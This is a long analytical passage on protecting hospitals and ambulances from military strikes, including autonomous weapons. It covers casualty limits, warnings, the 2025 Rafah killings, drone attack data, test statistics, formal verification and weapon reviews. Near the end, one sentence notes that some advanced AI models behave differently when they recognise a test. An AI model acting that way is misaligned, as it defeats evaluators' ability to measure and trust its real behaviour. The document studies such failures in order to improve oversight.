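Abraham's sources also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The military replied that it assessed each strike individually. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed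 the law. The limit of about 20 is therefore better supported than the claims about approval times.

The law requires an attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the particular attack, but a fixed limit accounts only for the harm. Under a limit of 20, a strike expected to kill 19 civilians passes whether the target is a brigade commander or a clerk. An army can use such a limit well if it sends every strike above the number to a more senior officer and still requires a judgement on the strikes below it. If staff stop judging the strikes below the limit, they are treating it as permission for those strikes.

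A limit can also leave out the harm that matters most to a hospital. In *Attacks on the medical mission*, Maon (2026), the legal director of Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the assessment has to include foreseeable indirect harm. Suppose staff expect a strike beside a clinic to kill 12 people in the blast and destroy the dialysis machines that keep another 15 alive. If those patients have nowhere else to go, the expected toll is 27, but a form that counts only people near the explosion will show 12.

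The limit also applies to each strike separately. Fifty strikes with 18 expected deaths each add up to 900 expected deaths, and that total may not appear in any of the fifty files.

A reviewer should ask for all the estimates, including those for strikes that staff revised or refused. If 40 of 200 estimates fall between 18 and 20 and only three between 21 and 23, staff may be adjusting their figures to stay within the limit. The pattern may also be innocent, because planners whose estimates exceed the limit may switch to a smaller bomb. Earlier drafts would show whether they changed the weapon or only the number of people they assumed were at home.

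### A warning that patients cannot act on

A warning is meant to give the hospital a chance to stop the alleged misuse. Maon argues that it should describe the acts precisely, even if this compromises intelligence sources or tactical surprise, which is a stricter position than Gillard's. According to MSF, warring parties often fail to give timely warnings, so staff cannot answer an allegation or move their patients.

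An army can warn a hospital and still give it too little time to evacuate its patients. Suppose 40 patients can't walk, the hospital has six ambulances that carry two patients each, and a round trip to the next hospital takes 90 minutes. Twelve patients leave at once and another twelve after an hour and a half. If the deadline is two hours, 16 patients are still in the hospital when it passes. Even if nothing delays the ambulances, the last of them can't leave for another two and a half hours.

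A false allegation is worse for the hospital, because staff can't stop misuse that isn't happening. They can search the basement and report that they found nothing, but an attacker who trusts his intelligence more than their reply will record the warning as unheeded. He has then met the condition for attacking, although that condition was supposed to expose mistaken claims. Software could make this routine by sending warnings to a hundred clinics in a minute from a number that nobody answers.

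The reviewer should ask for the warning, proof that the hospital's managers received it, their replies, and the observations made after the deadline that showed the misuse continuing. If the file has no such observations, the army attacked based on the original allegation. The reviewer could also call the number in the warning at three in the morning to check that someone answers. Maon reports that MSF has kept hospitals open in war zones where the parties set up simple procedures such as hotlines.

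### Reclassifying a medical site on thin evidence

Staff can also avoid the constraint by reclassifying the building in the database. Maon describes decisions about whether a building has lost protection as one-sided and based on secret intelligence, which armies will probably never share. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell how much evidence an army required.

Evidence of misuse may be weaker than it sounds, because in most places few hospitals are misused. In an invented example, fighters are misusing five of the 100 hospitals in a region. An intelligence indicator, such as an unusual pattern of radio traffic, appears at 80 per cent of the misused hospitals and 20 per cent of the others. It will flag four misused hospitals and 19 others, so it is right about one time in six. An analyst who knows only that the indicator "detects 80 per cent of misuse" could easily take it as near proof.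 Even if staff also require a second indicator that is just as reliable and fully independent, a hospital that shows both is still slightly more likely not to be misused (3.8 expected cases against 3.2).

Software makes a bad reclassification spread faster. Once someone changes a building's code in the database, every system that reads it treats the building as unprotected, and the people using those systems may not know how weak the evidence for the change was.

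For each change, a reviewer should ask for the evidence available at the time, the innocent explanations that staff considered, the name of the officer who approved it, and the date it lapses. Maon would require authorisation from the highest level of command before any military action that affects a medical facility. The reviewer should also check when the reason was recorded, because a reason recorded after the strike can't have been the basis for the decision.

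### The Rafah killings of 23 March 2025

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah, in southern Gaza, opened fire on ambulances and a fire engine, and later on a United Nations vehicle. They killed eight Palestine Red Crescent medics, six civil defence workers and a UN employee. A week later, rescuers recovered the bodies from a shallow grave. No autonomous weapon is known to have been involved.

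The military first said the vehicles had approached suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals. But one of the dead medics, Rifaat Radwan, had been filming on his phone. His video, which The New York Times published in early April, shows clearly marked vehicles driving with headlights and emergency lights on before the shooting starts. The military then said its account of the lights had been mistaken.

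On 20 April the military published its own inquiry, which found professional failures, breaches of orders and a failure to report the incident fully. It said the deputy battalion commander in charge had thought the vehicles belonged to Hamas, partly because of poor visibility at night. The military dismissed him, citing in part an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded the brigade commander. It also said six of the dead were Hamas members but published no evidence. The Red Crescent rejected the findings and demanded an independent investigation.

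If Radwan's phone had not survived, the military's record would have described unlit vehicles approaching troops at night. Munther Abed, a Red Crescent medic who survived the attack, said publicly that the ambulances' lights had been on, but it would have been his word against the soldiers'. An army whose rule says "do not fire on vehicles showing emergency lights" could have concluded that the soldiers complied. That rule would also have been wrong, because an ambulance with its lights off is still protected.

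Any rule based on visible signals has this problem, including one in an autonomous weapon. If the weapon logs "no flashing light detected", a reviewer can't tell from the entry whether the light was off or the detector missed it. The reviewer needs a record that the attacker doesn't control. An ambulance could send its position and the state of its lights to a dispatch centre every few seconds, and the centre could store a copy abroad. Investigators could then compare that record with the weapon's log even if the vehicle burned. The centre would have to protect its records of ambulance movements, because an enemy might want to steal them.

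A reviewer assessing the claim about the six Hamas members should also ask what the troops knew when they fired. Membership established weeks later could not have informed the decision to fire, and membership alone would not show that the convoy was doing anything other than rescue work.

### When fighters use hospitals and ambulances

Armed forces do misuse medical sites. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), an annual count of violence against health care, records takeovers of health facilities for non-medical purposes in seven countries and territories in 2025. More than 47 per cent of these incidents were in Myanmar, where the armed forces occupied hospitals that other parties then attacked and seized.

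Over ten years, armed groups and soldiers entered or occupied health facilities about 3,000 times, according to figures from the monitoring group Insecurity Insight cited by Médecins du Monde (2026). The total includes armed incursions as well as occupations, so it doesn't measure how many hospitals were used for fighting. An incursion can be a raid to arrest a patient, which is an attack on medical care rather than a defender's abuse of it.

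In one well-documented case, in January 2018, a Taliban attacker drove an ambulance full of explosives through a checkpoint in Kabul, reportedly after telling police he was taking a patient to hospital, and killed about a hundred people.

Others are partly documented. In November 2023 the Israeli military showed journalists a tunnel under al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City, and American intelligence agencies later said they were confident that Hamas had used the complex. The Washington Post concluded that the published evidence did not show the command centre that Israel had described before its raid. Evidence that a hospital was misused in some way can therefore fall short of proving the specific claim used to justify an attack.

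Real misuse makes the next allegation easier to believe. After the Kabul bombing, a guard had reason to fear every ambulance, including those carrying patients. False allegations remove the incentive to keep fighters out of hospitals. If an enemy will attack a hospital whether or not fighters are in it, the fighters lose little by moving in, and the managers lose their best argument for keeping them out. Truth Hounds' *Calculated Harm* (2026) includes a chapter on pro-Russian Telegram channels that frame emergency responders in Ukraine as targets.

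MSF says medical facilities now have to prove they are not military targets. This reverses the legal presumption that they are not, and a hospital can hardly meet the demand, because finding its basement empty this morning doesn't show who was there last night. A reviewer can reasonably ask defenders for some records, such as orders that keep weapons and troops out of hospitals and reports of what commanders did when fighters ignored those orders. The Coalition wants states to enforce no-weapons policies in health facilities. But missing paperwork at a village clinic is not evidence that anyone misused the clinic.

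### Drones, and who chose the target

The Coalition's figures for drone-delivered explosives show a steep rise in two countries.

| Incidents affecting health care | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 286 | 410 |
| Ukraine | 137 | 296 |
| Sudan | 3 | 24 |
| All other countries together | 146 | 90 |
| Drones as a share of all explosive-weapon incidents | 16% | 34% |

The doubling of the share overstates the growth in drone attacks because incidents with other explosive weapons fell from about 1,500 to about 800 (calculated from the percentages), while the ceasefire in Gaza was reducing the overall total. In 2025 drone strikes damaged or destroyed health facilities 246 times and killed 37 health workers. The Coalition attributes more than 70 per cent of the drone incidents to Russian forces.

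Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Care Under Attack* describes drones as "remotely piloted", and its headline figures don't separate weapons by how autonomous they are. It notes that short-range drones predominate in Ukraine, including models that an operator steers by live video. People therefore probably decided on most of these drone attacks, but the counts can't establish that for a particular strike.

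Barbar and Sirkin (2026) interviewed 21 officials, aid workers and researchers between July and December 2025 about efforts to protect health care for *Mapping report on actions and plans by states and civil society*, a study for a research consortium at the University of Manchester. They report that armed forces frequently use new technologies in attacks on medical services, though they didn't count attacks. Several government officials with humanitarian portfolios knew little or nothing of the Coalition's reports. Some interviewees also said that many incident records don't properly document the weapon. If a record omits the model of drone that hit a clinic, nobody can work out later whether it could select its own target.

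The missing detail affects judgements about intent. Mangat and Hrytsei (2026), in *Armed Attacks Resulting in Harm to Emergency Responders in Ukraine*, recorded 109 incidents involving emergency responders such as firefighters between November 2025 and May 2026, 78 of them with drones. In six incidents, short-range drones attacked responders in moving vehicles. Mangat and Hrytsei treat this as strong evidence of intent, because such drones can usually follow a visibly marked fire engine and hit it precisely. The inference is reasonable as long as a person is watching the drone's video. If software chose the target in the last few seconds, the video would no longer show that anybody had decided to hit a fire engine. A commander could also blame the software for an operator's choice.

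Investigators can sometimes settle the question from wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ruberry (2026) reported the attack under the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* gives details from The New York Times. Operators reportedly sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of the station.

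Specialists who examined such drones pointed to the lack of antennas for remote control and to a small Nvidia computer. Its unencrypted data included images of the terrain and code listing the types of object to attack. Much of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the case is borderline under the definition because people had already picked the station. Although the case did not involve health care, it shows how much evidence investigators need. If the computer had burned or its data had been encrypted, they would have had only the missing antennas as evidence and would have had to guess the rest.

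A reviewer examining a drone strike on an ambulance should ask for the wreckage, the radio frequencies recorded nearby and any video the operator received. Without them, the reviewer should enter "unknown" under "degree of autonomy" rather than assume the drone was remotely piloted because most drones are.

### Whether numbers hide judgement or expose it

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains that limits and scores multiply when armies adopt AI because software can't apply a standard such as what a reasonable commander would do until somebody converts it into quantities. Vestner argues that this conversion will make the law itself more "objective" over time.

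Critics can answer that converting the judgement into a fixed limit only moves it to where fewer people notice it. Whoever sets a limit of 20 civilian deaths has decided hundreds of future cases without seeing any of them. The officer who later applies the limit may feel that the decision has already been made.

Anyone can check whether a numerical estimate was wrong by comparing it with the actual toll. Suppose an army expected an average of three civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes, and investigators later count 900 deaths. The estimates were a third of the true toll, so the army should correct its method. Investigators could not make this comparison if the army had recorded only that the expected harm was "not excessive".

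This is a good argument for recording estimates, but a weaker one for basing the decision to strike on them alone. An audit can show that an estimate of three deaths should have been nine, but not whether nine was too many for the target, because that depends on the value of the attack and on a moral comparison that the data don't contain. An army gets most of the benefit if it requires officers to write down a predicted toll before each strike and explain in words why the target justifies it.

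The quality of the records also matters. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo warns that AI systems are hard to explain and trace, which could seriously hamper an investigation. She thinks better logs of decisions, including tamper-resistant ones, could help investigators. She adds that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it, so failing to configure a platform properly could itself breach the duty to take precautions.

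A tamper-resistant log would record that an approval took 20 seconds, but it wouldn't make the approval any more careful. A reviewer could see the 20 seconds only with access to the log. Maon points out that international tribunals can't meet the criminal standard of proof without restricted military information. If only the army can read the log, the army can correct its own estimates, but neither a court nor the hospital that lost its patients can use the log.

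## Testing whether protection works and not only the rule

Records of approvals and strikes reveal a failed protection rule only after the weapon has hit someone. Testers can find the failure earlier if they check what happens to medical vehicles as well as whether the weapon followed its rule.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) divides testing into two parts. Engineers use developmental testing to find faults during design, and DoD (2025) is the guidebook for autonomous systems. Operational testing examines how a system performs in the conditions it was built for, and DoD (2024) is the manual. Neither is routine yet, and according to DoD's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and the methods are still emerging.

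### From the purpose to the test report

A test of a protected-target constraint can follow these steps:

1. State the purpose as an outcome that somebody can count, such as "the weapon hits at most one in 10,000 of the medical vehicles it encounters".
2. List the situations in which the army expects to use the weapon.
3. Build test cases that the developer has not seen.
4. Run them, and measure outcomes as well as compliance with the rule.
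5. State the conditions outside which the result does not hold.

Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four types of vehicle, three states of marking and three viewing angles make 720 combinations. That is too many to test thoroughly, so testers have to choose the most common and the most dangerous ones, such as an unmarked armoured ambulance at dusk. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) proposes building test scenarios around factors relevant to the law of war, in the setting where the army intends to operate. It also proposes better communication between armed forces and aid organisations, which would make models of the civilian environment more accurate. For example, an ambulance service could tell testers how many of its vehicles have no emblem, which an arms manufacturer probably doesn't know.

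A separate team should supply test vehicles, drivers and locations that the developer has never had access to. New photographs of the same five ambulances are not enough, because the software may have learned to recognise those five vehicles. The team should also use each vehicle's assignment and use to decide whether it is medical, because labelling vehicles from pictures led to a protection rate of 57 per cent being reported as 95 per cent.

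During the runs, the weapon can carry a dummy warhead while observers record each vehicle it would have hit. The table shows how a measure of compliance with the rule can differ from a measure of whether protection works.

| Rule | Letter measure | Purpose measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire on an emblem | No release on a detected emblem | Share of medical vehicles harmed, marked or not |
| Check the no-strike list | Share of aim points that staff checked | Share of working medical sites hit, listed or not |
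| Hold fire when unsure | Share of "unsure" results followed by a hold | Medical vehicles hit when the software was sure |
| Warn before attacking a misused hospital | Share of attacks with a warning on file | Patients still inside when the deadline passes |
| Do not strike hospitals | Number of hospitals hit | Change in admissions and ambulance journey times |

In the earlier example of a road with 50 medical vehicles, a weapon that held fire whenever it detected an emblem would score 100 per cent on the first measure of compliance with the letter of the rule, yet hit 27 of the vehicles. CNAS (2025), from a Washington think tank, warns more generally that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

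Testers also need to count the lawful targets that the weapon attacks, because a weapon that never fires would have a perfect score for protecting ambulances. Some harm can't appear on a test range. For example, patients wait longer when ambulance drivers refuse to take a patrolled road, so testers have to collect journey times in the field.

The final statement of conditions should be specific, for example one version of the software, one daylight camera, vehicles seen from less than 600 metres, and visibility of at least two kilometres. Outside those limits the miss rate is unknown and could be high. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, if anything, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. A useful test report therefore also lists every kind of object that triggered the weapon by mistake.

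### How many trials are enough

Suppose the weapon encounters 300 ambulances in independent trials and spares every one. A weapon that hits 1 per cent of ambulances would still achieve this result about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At 95 per cent confidence, the result therefore rules out only hit rates above about 1 per cent.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. After *n* trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing with that confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, and every miss raises the number of trials needed.

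| Misses observed | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 |

The figures are rounded, and each applies to a single situation. Supporting a 1 per cent limit separately in all 720 situations above would take about 216,000 trials. An army can reduce the number of trials by limiting where and when it uses the weapon.

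At a miss rate of 1 per cent, 500 encounters would produce five expected misses. If testers observed exactly five misses in 500 trials, they could claim only that the true rate is below about 2.1 per cent. They should also check which vehicles the weapon missed. If all five were among the 25 armoured ambulances in the test, the miss rate for those was 20 per cent, and the average of 1 per cent would mislead a commander near the front.

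A failed trial shows that a system can fail, but not how often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003, which does not by itself show that a system exceeds a limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from three failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.0008. Thirty failures in 10,000 trials give the same estimate but make a true rate below 0.001 very unlikely.

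A drug trial that finds no side effects raises the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. An army that reports hitting no ambulances in six months should have to answer the same questions. If nobody inspected the wrecks, its report is not evidence of a low miss rate.

These calculations treat the trials as the only evidence, but an assessor usually knows something about the software before the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a method that combines the assessor's prior confidence with the test results and draws the most pessimistic conclusion the two allow. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident before the test that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. After 300 independent successes,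 the assessor can be at least 94 per cent confident that it is no higher than 1 per cent. If the assessor's prior confidence was only 10 per cent, the same 300 successes would raise that figure to only 63 per cent.

### Similar trials and simulated ones

The formula 3 ÷ *n* requires independent trials. If testers drive ten ambulances past the weapon 30 times each, they have 300 passes. But if every pass by the same ambulance gave the same result, they would have only ten independent trials, and a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

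Usually the passes are partly alike. The effective number of trials is then roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of passes per ambulance and ρ is the correlation between results for the same ambulance. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 passes are worth about 19 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 14 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Salako and Zhao describe several reasons why software failures cluster. Conditions that the software handles badly may persist for some time, or the first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. If low sun blinds the camera for ten minutes, the weapon may fail to recognize any of the ambulances in a convoy. Testers who spread the vehicles over many mornings would measure a low average failure rate and overlook the risk of losing the whole convoy.

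Salako and Zhao show that assessors who doubt that trials are independent can be less confident after an unbroken run of successes than after a run with some failures. This is probably because isolated failures show that results vary between trials, whereas an unbroken run might come from repeating one favourable condition.

Simulation makes it easy to run large numbers of trials, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. If its programmers forgot that mud can hide an emblem, 30,000 simulated ambulances will produce no misses from mud. Zero misses in those trials would support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000 in the simulator, but would establish very little about the miss rate for real ambulances on muddy roads.

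Testers can check how far to trust a simulator by recreating real trials in it. If the weapon fails to recognise the same protected vehicles in both, the simulator has probably captured what matters in those conditions. If the weapon fails on 5 per cent of vehicles in both, but on different vehicles, the matching rates may be a coincidence. Even an unreliable simulator is useful for finding failures, since testers can check each suspected failure with a real vehicle.

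### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a way of proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For a veto, the property might be: if the detector flags protection, the weapon does not release. In logical notation it is

□(flag → ¬release)

where □ means "at every moment", → means "if, then" and ¬ means "not".

One common method is model checking. The model checker starts from the software's initial state, tries every input the software could receive, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state where the flag is up and the weapon releases, it reports the sequence of inputs that led there. If it finds no such state, the property holds for every possible run.

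Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 combinations at each step and therefore about a trillion sequences over ten steps. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, which the checker needs to explore only once. A proof can therefore cover a combination that occurs once in 10,000 runs, whereas 300 random trials would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it.

But the property contains no mention of ambulances, only of flags.

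| On the road | Detector | Weapon | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Flags protection | Holds | Satisfied |
| Ambulance | Flags protection | Releases | Violated |
| Ambulance | No flag | Releases | Satisfied |
| Troop carrier | No flag | Releases | Satisfied |

The proof rules out only the second row. Even a sound proof does not cover an ambulance that the detector never flagged.

A weapon with its detector unplugged would also satisfy the property, because the flag would never go up. Logicians call this vacuously true. A reviewer should also ask the developer to show that the flag can go up while the weapon is operating, and that raising it stops an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead.

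#### Verification of autonomous agents

Researchers have verified real decision-making programs this way, though the examples here do not involve weapons. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) covers programs for satellites, search-and-rescue robots and cruise control in cars. Each program stores "beliefs" (the information it currently holds about the world), goals and plans. It uses these to choose its actions, so a model checker can examine the reasons for each choice.

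Dennis and colleagues proved that the program never chooses an action that is bad according to the information it has. They did not try to prove that nothing bad ever happens, because that would require an accurate model of the outside world. The model checker supplied every possible combination of incoming information, so the result did not depend on which combinations were likely. It did depend on a separate analysis of the control system that turns the program's decisions into movement. Dennis and colleagues state that any guarantee covers the system's decisions and not its external effects. A weapon that misidentified an ambulance as a troop carrier could pass such a proof and destroy the ambulance.

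Other verified programs relied on similar assumptions:

- *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a project in which researchers encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air and verified that the program making the executive decisions always followed them. The proof applies to the rules as the researchers encoded them.
- *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, a program that ranks plans by the ethical principles they violate. Researchers verified that it chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other option is worse. But a separate planning system supplies the plans with the affected principles already marked. If that system failed to mark a plan as dangerous to a hospital, Ethan could choose the plan and the proof would still be correct.

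*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) reports that the model checker these projects used for such programs works on the code that will run. This avoids the risk that engineers verify a simplified model and then install something different. Developers could also translate the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what the system is supposed to do. A medic who read "the weapon never fires at anything it believes to be an ambulance" might well ask how often it misidentifies ambulances.

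Developers can prove properties that are more useful than the basic veto. One is that the weapon doesn't release unless the camera has reported a clear view within the last second. Another is that once the software has flagged an object, it keeps the flag until a person removes it. These would deal with the blocked camera and the lost track described earlier, but neither would help the detector recognise an ambulance.

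It makes sense to prove the decision logic correct and measure how often the detector fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies both approaches to a single program, using logical analysis and random sampling to bound its failure rate. This helps most when failures are rare but concentrated in particular kinds of input.

### Monitors that watch the detector

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the detector while the weapon is in use and raises an alarm when the detector seems likely to fail. It addresses cases where the detector never flags an ambulance, which the proof of the veto does not cover.

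In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for a detector that looks for people in photographs. A second, general-purpose vision model processes the same picture. The monitor converts each model's internal signals into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, treating them as directions in space. A small angle suggests that the detector is processing the picture correctly, and a wide one triggers an alarm. The researchers trained the monitor on pictures labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, and set the alarm so that it would wrongly reject 5 per cent of those in which it had missed nobody.

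| Pictures | People found by the detector |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no monitor | 64.3% |
| Ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted | 84.5% |
| Accepted pictures with rain, snow or fog | 71.4% |
| Accepted pictures, average of six unfamiliar types | 34.2% |

The improvement was large on ordinary photographs, where a simpler monitor based on similarity to the training pictures reached only 65.1 per cent. On the six unfamiliar types, the simpler monitor averaged 32.8 per cent, and the advantage over it nearly disappeared. Those types include cartoons and tattoos, which a weapon does not need to recognise, so the weather result is more relevant. In that test, the detector still missed almost three in ten people in pictures the monitor had accepted.

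This test used a person detector and a standard set of photographs, so the percentages don't transfer to ambulances. The pattern may transfer, because a monitor trained on familiar pictures can become unreliable in the same strange conditions as the detector. Testers should report how many medical vehicles both the detector and the monitor miss. The alarm must also lead to a hold. A crew that finds most alarms are false will have the same reason to loosen the monitor as to raise the veto's threshold.

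### Independent teams and software updates

Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails in known situations. A team that searches for failures can find situations the trials left out, particularly if its members don't work for the developer and gain nothing if the weapon passes. The team might include a paramedic and a vehicle mechanic, who would think of cases a programmer would miss, such as an ambulance towing another or one with its rear doors open.

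Two teams that look for failures separately can estimate how many types both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 types, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, so they have found 16 in total. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it was equally likely to find any type, its 10 are about half of all the types, so there are about 20 and both teams have missed about four. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures. This method estimates only the number of types, so testers still need random trials to learn how often each one occurs.

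When the developer fixes the failures and issues new software, the old test results may no longer apply. Suppose an update corrects ten misses on civilian-style ambulances but introduces four on armoured ones. The total falls by six, but the weapon is now more dangerous near the front, where armoured ambulances are used. Testers should rerun the old cases to find new failures, then use fresh cases to estimate the miss rate, because the developer may have adjusted the software to the cases it already knew.

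Some earlier evidence may still apply after a system or its environment changes. Salako and Zhao describe research on "improvement arguments", in which an assessor has grounds to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one, or that a new environment is no harder. That belief may be easy to justify after a change to the radio menu, but much harder after retraining the detector, because retraining can change the result for any picture.

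A weapon can also pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly. One with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of sparing all 300 ambulances in a fresh test. If the developer makes ten changes that have no effect and runs a fresh test after each, the chance of at least one perfect result is about 40 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs to see the results of every test, not only the last.

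### From the test range to the war

Even a large, honestly run test measures performance only under test-range conditions. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Enemies may hack them, feed them false signals or disguise objects, and the weapons may interact with other systems in unforeseen ways. Blycha and colleagues add that an autonomous military system may have to operate without communications and alongside allied forces' systems. A test of a single weapon with a good radio link covers neither condition.

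Medical services also change their behaviour. Crews remove emblems, add jammers, drive without lights and put patients in ordinary vans. If 80 per cent of the ambulances in the test had emblems but only 30 per cent do after a year of war, the detector may work as well as it did on the range while the weapon hits many more ambulances. The army should compare the vehicles in the test with those now in use, and stop relying on the test's conclusion when they no longer match.

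*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no single reliability figure can hold for all places and users. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine who keeps it clean will have fewer failures than a novice. The article also distinguishes reliability from good results. An anti-radiation missile predictably homes in on the strongest radio source, even when that source is civilian. Similarly, a weapon could reliably attack everything shaped like a troop carrier, including armoured ambulances.

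Some advanced AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, but this matters little for the typical detector in a weapon, which has fixed outputs and no information about what a test is for. A detector may still respond to the backdrop of the test range, so its results there could also differ from its results in the field. The concern would apply more directly if an army let a general-purpose language model plan missions or choose between targets.

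### Which standard the weapon should meet

A test can measure how often a weapon hits what it should spare, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon would hit 2 per cent of the ambulances on a particular road, soldiers with anti-tank rockets would hit 5 per cent, and a drone whose operator confirms each target would hit 1 per cent. The weapon would be better than the soldiers and worse than the drone. If the maximum were fixed at one in 10,000, the weapon's rate would be 200 times too high.

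#### As good as a human

Matching human performance seems a fair standard, because it would be odd to reject a machine that hits fewer ambulances than the soldiers it replaces. Developers of self-driving cars often use this standard, and they have a figure for human drivers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it is at least that safe.

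No comparable figure seems to exist for soldiers and ambulances. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which shows that human error is common among strikes that went wrong. Calculating a miss rate would also require counting every time soldiers saw an ambulance and correctly held fire, which armies rarely have a reason to record. Cauderay's trials measured how far away people could see an emblem, but not whether they would have fired. Investigations such as the one into Kunduz explain single errors in detail but don't show how often they happen.

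An army could measure human performance by giving its own crews the same test cases as the weapon. Detecting a small difference would take many tests. If the weapon failed to recognise 4 per cent of ambulances and crews failed to recognise 5 per cent, testers would need roughly 6,700 independent encounters for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The crews would also have to be under realistic pressure, because a rested soldier at a screen may do much better than a frightened one on a road.

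#### As good as existing weapons

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. It rejects a direct comparison between machine and human because soldiers maintain autonomous weapons, decide where to use them and respond to their faults. Comparing the two groups of people is closer to the choice a commander faces. The tests should therefore also include the crews who will operate the weapon, since the manufacturer's experts may get better results than they would.

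The test result depends heavily on which existing weapon the army picks for comparison. A mine with a pressure plate can't recognise an ambulance, so almost any veto would be an improvement. An operator who can watch a vehicle for a minute before deciding sets a much higher standard. The ICRC's reading of the duty to take precautions favours the stricter comparison. In its view, an attacker can't use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon, and the law may require choosing that other weapon. The ICRC also says that technical features, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, don't fulfil the duty by themselves. A good test result would therefore not settle whether a commander may use the weapon on a particular day.

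#### A fixed maximum

A fixed maximum needs no data on human error, and testers can state in advance what result would fail, but the number is hard to choose. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a risk matrix that combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They would also consider how good the evidence for those judgements is and how much risk the affected community is willing to accept. Under this approach, a small chance of hitting a full hospital could be unacceptable even if the same chance of damaging an empty van were tolerable.

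Blanchard and colleagues want people with different interests to set the thresholds together in a recognised forum, but acknowledge that the relevant community is hard to define internationally. Ambulance crews and their patients bear most of the risk, and they may live in a country that has no say over the weapon.

The maximum also has to be testable. Verifying a limit of one in ten million would take about 30 million independent trials without a miss, so in practice an army would be relying on assumptions. Like the casualty limit for each strike, a limit per encounter doesn't restrict the total.

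An army could apply more than one standard. It could set a maximum miss rate for each situation, including one for armoured and unmarked ambulances, and not use the weapon where tests don't show that it stays within the limit. Where the weapon passes, the commander would still have to compare it with the other weapons available, because a weapon that hits one ambulance in 200 is a poor choice when another could do the same job and hit one in 2,000.

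## Reviewing the weapon, keeping records and verifying between states

A state has to decide whether its forces may use an autonomous weapon at all before a commander can compare it with the alternatives. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal check is called a weapon review.

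### What the reviewer should ask for

Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through defence ministry lawyers who work with engineers and officers. The Protocol sets up no outside body to check their conclusion and does not require the state to publish it. Article 36 doesn't bind states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Türkiye, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy.

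The reviewer judges the weapon in general, while the commander has to judge a particular attack. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. Otherwise it is indiscriminate by nature, and the law prohibits it. The outcome of the review therefore depends heavily on how the developer defines those circumstances. A weapon meant for use against warships can pass without anyone testing how it responds to ambulances, and an army may later use it on a road. The reviewer can prevent this by approving the weapon only for stated conditions, but those conditions have to appear in the commander's orders as well as in the legal file.

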